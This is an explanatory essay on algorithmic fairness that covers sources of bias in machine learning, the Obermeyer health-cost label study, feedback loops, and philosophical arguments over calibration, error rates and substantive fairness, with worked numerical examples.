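A model's assumptions can still do harm when they are false for some people. Doctors use a blood test called HbA1c to diagnose and monitor diabetes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) cites research suggesting that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. A model that assumes a given HbA1c level means the same thing for everyone may work well only for the largest group, or for no group. Developers can replace that assumption, for instance by letting the relation between HbA1c and diabetes vary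 between groups.

### Where harm enters at each stage

Suresh and Guttag think the term "biased data" is too vague to guide a remedy. They imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A co-worker has a hiring model that seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds many more records of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings repeat the assessors' error.

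Their 2021 framework distinguishes seven sources of harm, which roughly follow the machine learning lifecycle. Most of the examples below come from it, but the image search example comes from the 2019 version.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate records reflect a world that produces harmful results | Women held 5% of chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that matched reality would show mostly men |
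| Representation bias | The data include too few people of some kind | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, came from the United States and 2.1% from India |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor proxy, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, although police patrol minority communities more heavily |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups that need different ones | General language tools mistake a local rapper's lyrics for aggression in young Chicagoans' tweets |
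| Learning bias | The training method favours common cases | Some methods of protecting privacy reduce the influence of underrepresented people's records |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will serve | Dark-skinned women appeared in 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not built to do | Courts use predictions of reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

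Suresh and Guttag give no checklist of remedies, because a checklist might imply that a complete set exists. A team can still repair many of these faults once it has found them. More pictures from India would help fill the gap in ImageNet, and a more balanced benchmark would reveal poor performance on dark-skinned women. Historical bias is harder to repair because the records are accurate. A team can over-sample some records to change what the model learns, but it first has to decide which pattern would be acceptable, which it can't learn from the data.

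Measurement bias is easy to miss because the test data usually contain the same error as the training data. It also doesn't average out with more records, as random label errors do.

### When health cost stood for health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced a large racial disparity to a single label. US health systems and insurers were using a commercial tool to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide extra nursing and appointments for people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. The tool did not use race as an input. Its label was medical cost in the following year, although the programmes were meant for patients with the greatest health needs.

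The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The tool was close to calibrated for cost but far from calibrated for health. Among the highest-scoring 5% of patients, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

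Both results are possible because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to understate Black patients' needs. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

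To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

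| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A team could have defended any of these labels, yet the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. Predicting illness would help a hospital that wanted to find ill patients but would work less well for one that mainly wanted to find expensive patients.

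The study also suggests that a model with a better label would have corrected much more of the error than doctors did. Doctors reviewed patients with high scores before the hospital enrolled them, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference well within chance, so the doctors corrected little of the error, if any. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have produced 26.9%.

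The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A team can evidently remove most of a large bias without a special fairness algorithm. But the experiment does not show complete removal. The new label still included cost, and counts of chronic conditions depend on diagnoses, which doctors miss more often in some groups.

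New York's financial and health regulators reacted quickly. In a letter of 25 October 2019, they told UnitedHealth Group, which sold a tool called Impact Pro, to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prohibited discrimination through decision-support tools in patient care. Providers had until May 2025 to comply, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that changing priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made enforcement less certain. HHS (2026) announced in June that a court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but that its "core protections" remained in effect.

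Finding a better label is harder than retraining a model on it. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Obermeyer says that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, but "the hard part is: what is that other variable?" *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, introduces AEquity, a method meant to help with that choice by comparing how readily a model learns each candidate label in each group. Its developers tested it on the health-cost problem with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, half of them Black and half white. Even with this small sample, the method helped identify the label that produced the least bias. A team could therefore compare labels before it pays for a full dataset. But the method can only rank labels that somebody has already proposed and recorded.

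*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of validity as a measure of need, so ethical review has to begin before a team trains its model. This is true of tests that pool all patients, because cost and illness are highly correlated overall. But cost would have failed a test that compared it with illness separately for Black and white patients, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem.

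### Trusting the records or assuming equal groups

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the cost label against laboratory results. Often no such check is available. Suppose police in two districts, North and South, each follow 1,000 people after their release from prison, and rearrest 180 in North and 90 in South. At least two different sets of events could have produced these records.

| | North | South |
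|---|---|---|
| **History 1:** people who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Share of them arrested | 60% | 30% |
| **History 2:** people who reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| Share of them arrested | 45% | 45% |
| **Recorded arrests in either history** | 180 | 90 |

In the first history, people in both districts behave alike, but the police catch twice the share of offenders in North as in South. In the second, people in North reoffend twice as often and the police are equally effective in both places. A model trained on the arrests will give North twice South's average score in either case, although only the second history would justify that difference.

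*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) names the assumptions people use to fill this gap. It distinguishes the construct space, the qualities a decision ought to depend on, from the observed space, the qualities somebody measured. Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", the two nearly match, so a college can compare applicants' real ability by their grades and test scores. Under "we're all equal", all groups look essentially the same in the construct space, so any large difference between groups in the records comes from the measuring. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies both assumptions to reoffending.

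Each assumption supports a different kind of rule. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the records can be trusted, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly also treats people with similar abilities similarly. This requires graded decisions, because any yes-or-no rule will separate some pair of nearly identical applicants at its threshold. If the groups are equal in ability, a rule that gives every group the same pattern of decisions does not discriminate between them, but otherwise it gives the better-performing group worse decisions than its members' abilities warrant.

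Neither assumption has to be entirely true. Friedler and colleagues note that biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference between groups. They also allow "we're all equal" to be read as a moral claim that groups differ but decision-makers should ignore the difference because people don't control its causes. Evidence about policing could not refute that claim, because the claim concerns what people are owed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise says that a dataset contains historical bias when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". Diagnosing historical bias therefore requires an assumption about how the groups would compare in a just world.

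On the factual reading, more evidence can sometimes show which of the assumptions is correct. Surveys of crime victims may record offences that never led to an arrest, and a college can check whether a test predicts later grades equally well in each group.

### When decisions shape the next records

The records can also get worse once a system is in use. Suresh and Guttag describe factory sites whose managers judge the quality of work by counting observed errors. Inspectors will find more errors at a site they watch more closely, which may lead managers to have it watched more closely still.

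Suppose workers at sites A and B both make errors in 10% of items. The company can inspect 1,000 items a week, and starts with 600 at A and 400 at B. Each week it moves 100 inspections to the site with more recorded errors.

| Week | Inspections at A | Inspections at B | Errors recorded at A | Errors recorded at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
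| 4 | 900 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

After five weeks, the company has recorded 400 errors at A and 100 at B, although workers at both sites are equally careful. A model trained on these totals would predict four times as many errors at A. Uneven inspections in the first week are enough to cause this, without any further prejudice. More data of the same kind would only strengthen the false impression that workers at A are less careful.

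Some of these loops preserve the original imbalance without increasing it. If the company divided its inspections in proportion to recorded errors, it would keep sending 600 to A and 400 to B, and the records would always seem to justify that split.

The company can break the loop by dividing the errors found at each site by the number of inspections there, which gives an error rate of 10% at both sites in every week that it inspects both. It could also reserve some inspections for items chosen at random. The first remedy is harder for police forces to apply, because they have no count of offences that nobody saw or reported.

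The city's training scheme has a related problem, because the city never learns whether the people it refused would have completed the training. If the model wrongly gives low scores to some kind of applicant, the city admits few of them and collects little evidence of the model's mistake. Admitting a small random sample of low-scoring applicants would supply the missing outcomes, but some of those places would go to people who drop out.

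## The view that fairness requires only some of the criteria

A conflict between fairness criteria is a dilemma only if fairness requires all of them. If it requires calibration but not equal error rates, developers should calibrate their scores and accept whatever error rates follow. Several philosophers and legal scholars respond to the impossibility theorems by arguing that fairness requires only some of the criteria, but they disagree about which ones. Some care most about what people can infer from a score, others about who is harmed by its errors.

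### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven proposed criteria by checking which ones a plainly fair predictor fails. Fairness cannot require a criterion that a fair predictor fails. The fairness of any real system for predicting human behaviour would be controversial, so Hedden uses an example with coins.

Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins have different chances of landing heads, and each is labeled with its true chance. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

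Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If each person flips once and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, room A gets 9 heads from the first group and 1 from the second, and room B gets 6 and 4.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
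| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

The predictor fails ten of the eleven criteria, including equal selection rates, equal error rates and predictive parity, even though the two rooms have the same base rate. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because a coin labelled 0.75 has the same chance of landing heads in either room. The rooms differ on the other measures because most of room A's coins are easy to predict, while all of room B's have nearly even odds. This is known as the problem of infra-marginality, in which error rates depend on how far people are from the threshold as well as on where the threshold is.

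Hedden then replaces the coins with people. A model gives each person a score that matches their real chance of reoffending, and the people are randomly assigned to two rooms. Error rates may well differ between the rooms, but the model has not been unfair to anyone because of their room. This is true even if past injustice explains why some people have high scores.

Hedden concludes that none of the eleven criteria, "except perhaps" calibration, is necessary for a prediction to be fair. Hedden also defends calibration because without it, the same score would support different conclusions about members of different groups. But Hedden doubts that calibration is sufficient for fairness, and accepts that failing another criterion can be evidence that something is wrong. The argument supports Northpointe less than it might seem to, because it implies that neither predictive parity nor equal error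 rates are necessary for fairness.

An obvious objection to Hedden's counterexample is that race, unlike room membership, has a history of oppression and affects the features people have. Hedden agrees, but points out that a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. That is correct if the criterion is meant to apply to any two groups. But the counterexample doesn't refute the narrower claim that error rates should be equal between groups when one of them has a history of disadvantage, because neither room has such a history.

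A score also usually reveals less about a person than a label does about a coin. The label gives the chance for that particular coin, while a model's score usually gives the share of similar people who had the outcome. David Gray Grant, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. Someone in a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan may therefore have no way to show it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness", a problem that does not arise for accurately labelled coins. *People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden that Hertweck (2023) summarises, likewise holds that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

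Other critics think fairness requires less than Hedden claims. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares algorithms with ordinary hiring and argues that fairness doesn't even require calibration.

### Base-rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva shares Hedden's view that fair scores reflect the facts, but considers calibration too strict. In 2022 Eva proposed base-rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B would complete the city's training scheme, the groups' average scores should be 30 percentage points apart. Any other gap would exaggerate or understate the difference between the groups.

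*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) reproduces Eva's example against calibration. In it, an algorithm scores drivers' risk from their credit ratings alone, and there are four equally common kinds of driver.

| Drivers | Actual risk | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

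The scores are not calibrated within age groups, since a score of 5% corresponds to a real risk of 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones. But both age groups have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so the scores satisfy base-rate tracking. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because its mistakes offset each other. Hu disagrees. Credit ratings don't predict young drivers' risk, yet a young driver with bad credit receives twice the score of one with good credit. An old driver with good credit, whose score is too high relative to a young driver's, does not benefit from the leniency shown to old drivers with bad credit.

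Replacing calibration with base-rate tracking does not avoid the impossibility theorems. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that base-rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equal error rates outside trivial cases. For yes-or-no predictions, equal error rates make the gap in selection rates equal to TPR − FPR times the gap in base rates. If positive predictions are scored 1 and negative ones 0, each group's selection rate is its average score, so base-rate tracking requires the gap in selection rates to equal the gap in base rates. When base rates differ, this is possible only if TPR − FPR = 1, which means the predictor makes no mistakes.

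Critics of COMPAS can also appeal to base-rate tracking, which doesn't depend on false positive rates. *Reevaluating COMPAS* (2023) reports that the tool satisfies predictive parity and weak calibration but departs significantly from base-rate tracking. Weak calibration requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in every group, but that rate need not equal the score. The gap between two groups' average scores can therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their reoffending rates, even when the tool is weakly calibrated.

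A standard objection to base-rate tracking is that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. In an example from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, airports scan everybody's bags even though some travellers are more likely than others to carry forbidden items. Most people consider this fair and would worry more about extra searches of higher-risk groups. This is a strong objection to a rule for how to treat people but a weaker one to a rule for predictions, because an airport could estimate travellers' risks accurately and still scan every bag.

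### Which groups must a score be calibrated for?

Supporters of calibration often say it is appealing because calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu argues that they don't, because each person belongs to many groups. In the example below, everyone has a risk score of 8 out of 10, and the eight groups are the same size. The table gives the share of each group that has the outcome.

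| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, since the average is 80% in every such group. It is badly miscalibrated by sex, with averages of 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. For Emily, a white woman of 20, the score suggests a probability of 80% if an official treats her as a white person, 67.5% if the official treats her as a woman, and 70% if the official uses her race, sex and age. Philosophers call the choice between such groups the reference class problem, and they have not agreed on a solution.

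Developers can calibrate a score for many overlapping groups at once, a technique called multicalibration. This narrows the problem, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because for any other predictor one could define a group of the people it gets wrong. Solving the reference class problem would not support the usual argument for calibration either. Officials who knew the right group for each person could look up the probability for that group, and would no longer need calibration to interpret a score.

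Hu's objection leaves Hedden with a difficult choice. If fairness requires calibration for every group, all imperfect predictors are unfair, which is the pessimistic conclusion Hedden wanted to avoid. If it requires calibration only for some groups, those groups must be chosen on grounds other than statistics. Eva accepts this and would choose groups for their social, political, economic and historical importance. But Hu thinks base-rate tracking involves a similar mistake. We can infer from two groups' default rates that two particular applicants are equally risky only if race is the right reference class for both.

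Calibration can still be useful despite the objection. Hu allows that it might be justified in some other way, for instance as a diagnostic that helps auditors find different kinds of unfairness. If a court discovers that Black and white defendants who score 8 reoffend at different rates, it still has good reason to distrust the score. But it can't infer from equal rates that each defendant's score is right.

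### What errors can reveal about a decision

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration and predictive parity concern what to believe, whereas complaints of unfairness usually concern what someone did. In one of Hellman's examples, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends treatment because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the consequences of a mistake differ.

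Simple algebra connects these costs to a threshold. Let W be the cost of wasting a place in the training scheme and R the cost of wrongly refusing one. Admitting an applicant with score s has an expected cost of (1 − s) × W, and refusing the same applicant has an expected cost of s × R. Admission is the better choice when

s > W / (W + R).

A threshold of 0.75, for instance, implies that wasting a place is three times as bad as wrongly refusing one. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

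Babic and Johnson King base a general theory on this connection in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (2023). They hold that fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for people in different groups, rather than on the outcomes for those groups, and that unequal concern results in different thresholds. If the city admitted applicants from A above 0.5 but required 0.75 from B, it would be treating a wasted place as worse when someone from B had it. But different thresholds don't always indicate unequal concern. Robert Long argues that where errors harm one group more than another, equal regard for those harms requires different thresholds. High bail, for example, may do more harm to people who are poor.

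Outsiders often cannot see the threshold a tool uses, but they can count its errors, so Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (44.85 ÷ 27.99) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.45 ÷ 47.72). The tool seems to give less weight to wrongly detaining a Black defendant than to wrongly detaining a white one.

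Hellman warns that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also depends on how much evidence of risk there is in each group. In the coin example, the predictor uses the same threshold in both rooms, but the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason for suspicion, not as unfairness in themselves. Babic and Johnson King also treat them as initial evidence only, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

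That suspicion should raise two questions. One is whether the records are accurate, since arrests, for instance, partly reflect where police patrol. The other is whether accurate records reflect earlier wrongs. Suppose people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. The board's predictions may be accurate, but it makes people suffer further for an injustice someone else did to them. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice".

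*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes testing such cases by asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. The paper argues that a predictive policing algorithm fails this test while a camera-based system passes it, and that punishing people on evidence that fails is morally worse. Applying the test requires a causal account of how the evidence arose, which error rates alone cannot provide.

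### When a model could serve a disadvantaged group better

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They also argue that developers commonly treat advantaged people as the normal case and build tools that work best for them. Exam-monitoring software, for example, may work worse on darker skin partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the standard. Using such software helps sustain the injustice that made it work badly.

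The injustice is worse when the shortfall was easy to avoid, when it has an objectionable cause such as training data from an unjust past, or when the organisation using the model is powerful. It is milder when the shortfall comes from what Lazar and Stone call a "genuinely innocent statistical artefact". They count Hedden's coins as one, because the rooms have no history of injustice and the predictions have no consequences. They add that the case would begin to look less fair if the game were repeated with prizes and penalties.

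Under Lazar and Stone's principle, unequal error rates are permissible if no reasonable effort could remove them, but even equal error rates are wrong if developers could reasonably have built a better model for the disadvantaged group. The principle's weak point is the word "disproportionate", because Lazar and Stone don't specify how large a loss to an advantaged group would be too large, and developers and regulators could reasonably disagree about this. They also don't specify which groups count.

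### Prediction or decision

These views differ partly because they concern different things. Hedden judges predictions, and thinks the remedy for unjust results may lie elsewhere. For example, a city worried about how a congestion charge affects poor drivers could keep the charge simple and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, an agency could keep an accurate model and change its thresholds, or a government could address the conditions that make one group riskier. Hedden admits that this is often politically impossible, and that developers may then have good reason to modify or abandon a model that is itself fair.

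Supporters of equal error rates reply that how much an error matters depends on its consequences. A false positive on COMPAS harms a defendant if it leads to jail, but may help if it leads to an offer of support services. Hedden instead concludes that if an error's harm depends on how the prediction is used, no particular pattern of errors can make a prediction unfair in every use.

Lazar and Stone take a middle position, holding that predictions can be unjust in themselves but should be kept separate from decisions. An official who justifies a decision by citing a prediction is reasoning in a circle if the developer shaped the prediction to produce that decision. Developers who adjust models to bring about their own idea of a just society may also bypass democratic choice. Lazar and Stone therefore recommend testing a model at a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold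 to people with the authority to make it.

Separating the two stages makes the theorems less restrictive. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2020 result by Reich and Vijaykumar that a calibrated score is compatible with equal error rates in the decisions based on it. The city could give both groups calibrated scores and then use a different threshold for each group to equalise the error rates. The decisions would still lack predictive parity, but they would satisfy someone who requires only calibrated scores and equal error rates. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, reach a similar compromise for the scores themselves by weakening calibration to a condition they call Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates in nontrivial cases.

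Philosophers disagree less than the debate suggests about whether a disparity that arises purely by chance can wrong anyone. Hedden thinks it cannot, and Babic and Johnson King's theory implies the same, since such a disparity doesn't reflect a lack of concern. Hellman distinguishes racial differences from differences between two random groups, and Lazar and Stone see no injustice in the coin case. The remaining disagreement is about how closely real disparities resemble the coin case. The answer depends on evidence about why a model makes more mistakes for one group.

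### What each view would have the city do

The city's two possible models for the training scheme treat group A identically and differ only in what they equalise for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| False positives and false negatives (people) | 100 and 100 | 160 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 20% ÷ 20% = 1 | 20% ÷ 20% = 1 | 5% ÷ 20% = 0.25 |

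Hedden would ask whether the scores behind the decisions are calibrated in both groups, and would not object to either set of error rates in themselves. Hedden would be inclined to include group membership as a feature if the model could not be calibrated without it. If too few people from B won places, the city could lower B's threshold or address whatever makes people from B drop out.

If an admission counts as a score of 1 and a refusal as 0, the predictive-parity model does better on Eva's criterion than the equal-error model. The predictive-parity model's selection rates are 30 points apart, the same gap as in the base rates, while the equal-error model's are only 18 points apart.

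Hellman's ratio is the same across groups under equal error rates but differs fourfold under predictive parity. A developer who followed Hellman would respond to that difference by checking group B's records and finding out whether poor schools or other past wrongs explain the group's low completion rate, but would not reject the predictive parity model because of it. Hellman prefers to make the model more accurate, if necessary by using group membership to determine which features matter for each group, and argues that US law permits this use more often than developers assume.

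Counting people instead of comparing rates reverses the result. A has equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. So does B under predictive parity, but under equal error rates B has four times as many false positives as false negatives. An auditor who uses error ratios as evidence of unequal care must therefore justify the choice of ratio. On Babic and Johnson King's theory, the city should examine the thresholds themselves, asking whether it requires a higher score from B's applicants and, if so, whether differences in the consequences of errors justify that.

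If B is a disadvantaged group, Lazar and Stone's principle favours the predictive-parity model. It makes 80 mistakes about B's applicants instead of 200, admits just as many of B's completers, and does not make group A worse off. But the total number of mistakes is a poor measure on its own. Refusing everyone from B would also produce only 200 mistakes, all of them refusals of people who would have completed the scheme.

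## The view that a fair model is the wrong target

Choosing between the city's two models does not explain why only a fifth of group B's applicants would finish the training, or settle what happens to the people the city turns away. Some critics think these questions matter more than any comparison of error rates. A model can meet whichever criteria its developers choose and still serve an unjust policy, so these critics want to examine the policy and the conditions behind it.

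### Formal and substantive fairness

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) starts from the distinction between formal and substantive equality in legal and political theory. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, by holding everyone to the same standard and considering only their characteristics at the moment of decision. Substantive equality aims to end caste-like social hierarchies, in which dominant groups treat others as inferior. A college that admits students strictly on grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, but it will also reproduce racial inequality, because Black and white children in the United States have very different chances of a good education.

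Green argues that most research on fair algorithms is formal in this sense. Calibration and equal error rates both compare a model's outputs with recorded outcomes, so a model that predicts perfectly satisfies both, whatever caused the outcomes. If a court used a perfect version of COMPAS to jail everyone who would otherwise be arrested again, it would jail 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants before trial, based on the rates in ProPublica's data.

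Green considers this result unjust because discrimination helped create the conditions that put Black defendants at higher risk, and detention would punish them for living in those conditions. Detention also makes people more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work later. Green accepts that differences in policing do not explain the whole gap in risk, so more accurate arrest records would not answer the objection.

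### Green's method applied to bail

Green argues that conflicts between fairness criteria become troubling when a disadvantaged group more often has the trait that counts against people and the decision punishes those who have it. A study of the model alone will miss both conditions. Green therefore proposes a three-step method and applies it to the decision to jail or release defendants before trial.

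In the first step, reformers diagnose the inequality by asking whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, Green accepts the ordinary fairness criteria. For bail, Green answers yes to both.

Next, reformers look for changes that would address what they found. Green's relational response, which draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow, reduces the disparity before anyone reaches court. Green suggests widening access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which studies have linked to lower crime, and repealing laws that criminalised certain behaviour to subjugate minorities. The structural response, based on the work of the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, reduces what is at stake in the decision. Courts could detain fewer people, or offer high-risk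 defendants support instead of detaining them. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

Reformers consider whether an algorithm would help only in the last step, and they may decide that it would not. Green's suggestions for bail include software that speeds up the clearing of old criminal records, which several US states already use, and models that direct support to people at high risk. Statistical analysis can also expose unjust practices, as it did when campaigners challenged the police tactic of stopping and frisking people in the street.

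### Whether the method escapes the theorem

The relational response can weaken the conflict between criteria. Suppose 800 people in group B would drop out of the city's scheme, 200 of them only because they lack childcare, and nobody in group A has this problem. If the city provides childcare, B's base rate rises from 20% to 40%. A model with the same error rates as before would admit 320 completers and 120 non-completers from B, so 73% of those admitted from B would finish, up from 50%, compared with 80% for group A. If childcare kept another 100 people from B on the course, the base rates would match and the conflict would disappear.

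Reducing crime in general would not have this effect, because reform has to help the higher-risk group more. Green infers from the studies of education, welfare and housing that such policies could narrow the racial gap in risk, but a policy can cut crime without narrowing the gap. If reoffending in the COMPAS data fell by ten percentage points in both groups, to 41% and 29%, the factor p / (1 − p) in Chouldechova's identity would be 1.7 times as large for Black defendants as for white defendants, up from 1.6 times now, and the conflict would be slightly worse.

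The structural response doesn't make it possible to meet all the fairness criteria at once. If a court offered high-risk defendants counselling instead of jail, its risk scores would still fail some of the criteria, but the failure would do less harm. Green partly concedes this, writing that without hierarchies or decisions that worsen them the impossibility "would not arise (or, at least, would not be so concerning)". Errors can still do harm in a helpful programme when places are scarce. The health tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was used to allocate extra care, and its errors kept seriously ill Black patients from receiving it.

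Green's method therefore gets around the theorem only where reform makes the base rates equal. Elsewhere it changes the goal from satisfying the criteria to reducing the harm a policy does to a disadvantaged group. That may be a better goal, but a court that uses risk scores in the meantime still has to choose which criteria they should meet.

### COMPAS without a racial gap

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, has since become more critical of the field. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) imagines that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's errors and asks whether using the tool would then have been just. Several objections would remain. Detaining people because of their risk means jailing them for crimes they have not committed, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible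 agents. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Jailing many people from one community also harms those left behind, and a risk tool may delay deeper reform by making a bad system look tolerable.

Narayanan claims that the debate about these objections matters and that the focus on racial gaps has crowded it out, but not that the objections are decisive. Equal error rates would not answer any of them. Narayanan thinks that calling an algorithm fair is a category error, which means applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing. Fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the organisation, its staff and the people it judges.

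In another example, one hiring tool scored the same video interview much higher when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Such a tool could pass a bias audit by rejecting men and women equally often, even if its scores didn't predict who can do the job. Employers use these tools mainly for lower-paid work, such as retail and call centres, so the indignity of performing for a machine falls mostly on poorer applicants. Fairness criteria usually apply to one system at a time, so they don't detect this pattern.

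### Why harm persists

Narayanan grants that the campaign against biased algorithms has had some successes. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after finding it was biased by gender. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and British police altered a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan credits these changes to public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

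In these cases, the algorithm had a fault that somebody could fix. Narayanan finds few others like them, and gives three root causes for the harm that persists in the rest. One is that the institution itself is broken, as critics say of the US bail system, and only a reform movement can fix it. Another is that people have no way to contest a decision. Dutch authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Organisations resist offering explanations and appeals because these require staff, and saving on staff was a main reason to automate.

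The remaining cause is political disagreement. In 2016, Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency. An investigation found that the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share among white residents. Narayanan thinks Amazon's approach was unjust because it perpetuated older inequalities, but doubts that any fairness definition can settle how much of the country's past injustice a retailer must remedy. Scholars could write a definition to support almost any answer. Narayanan would leave the question to democratic politics, where a criterion the public rejects will fail however well philosophers defend it.

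### Studying the whole bureaucracy

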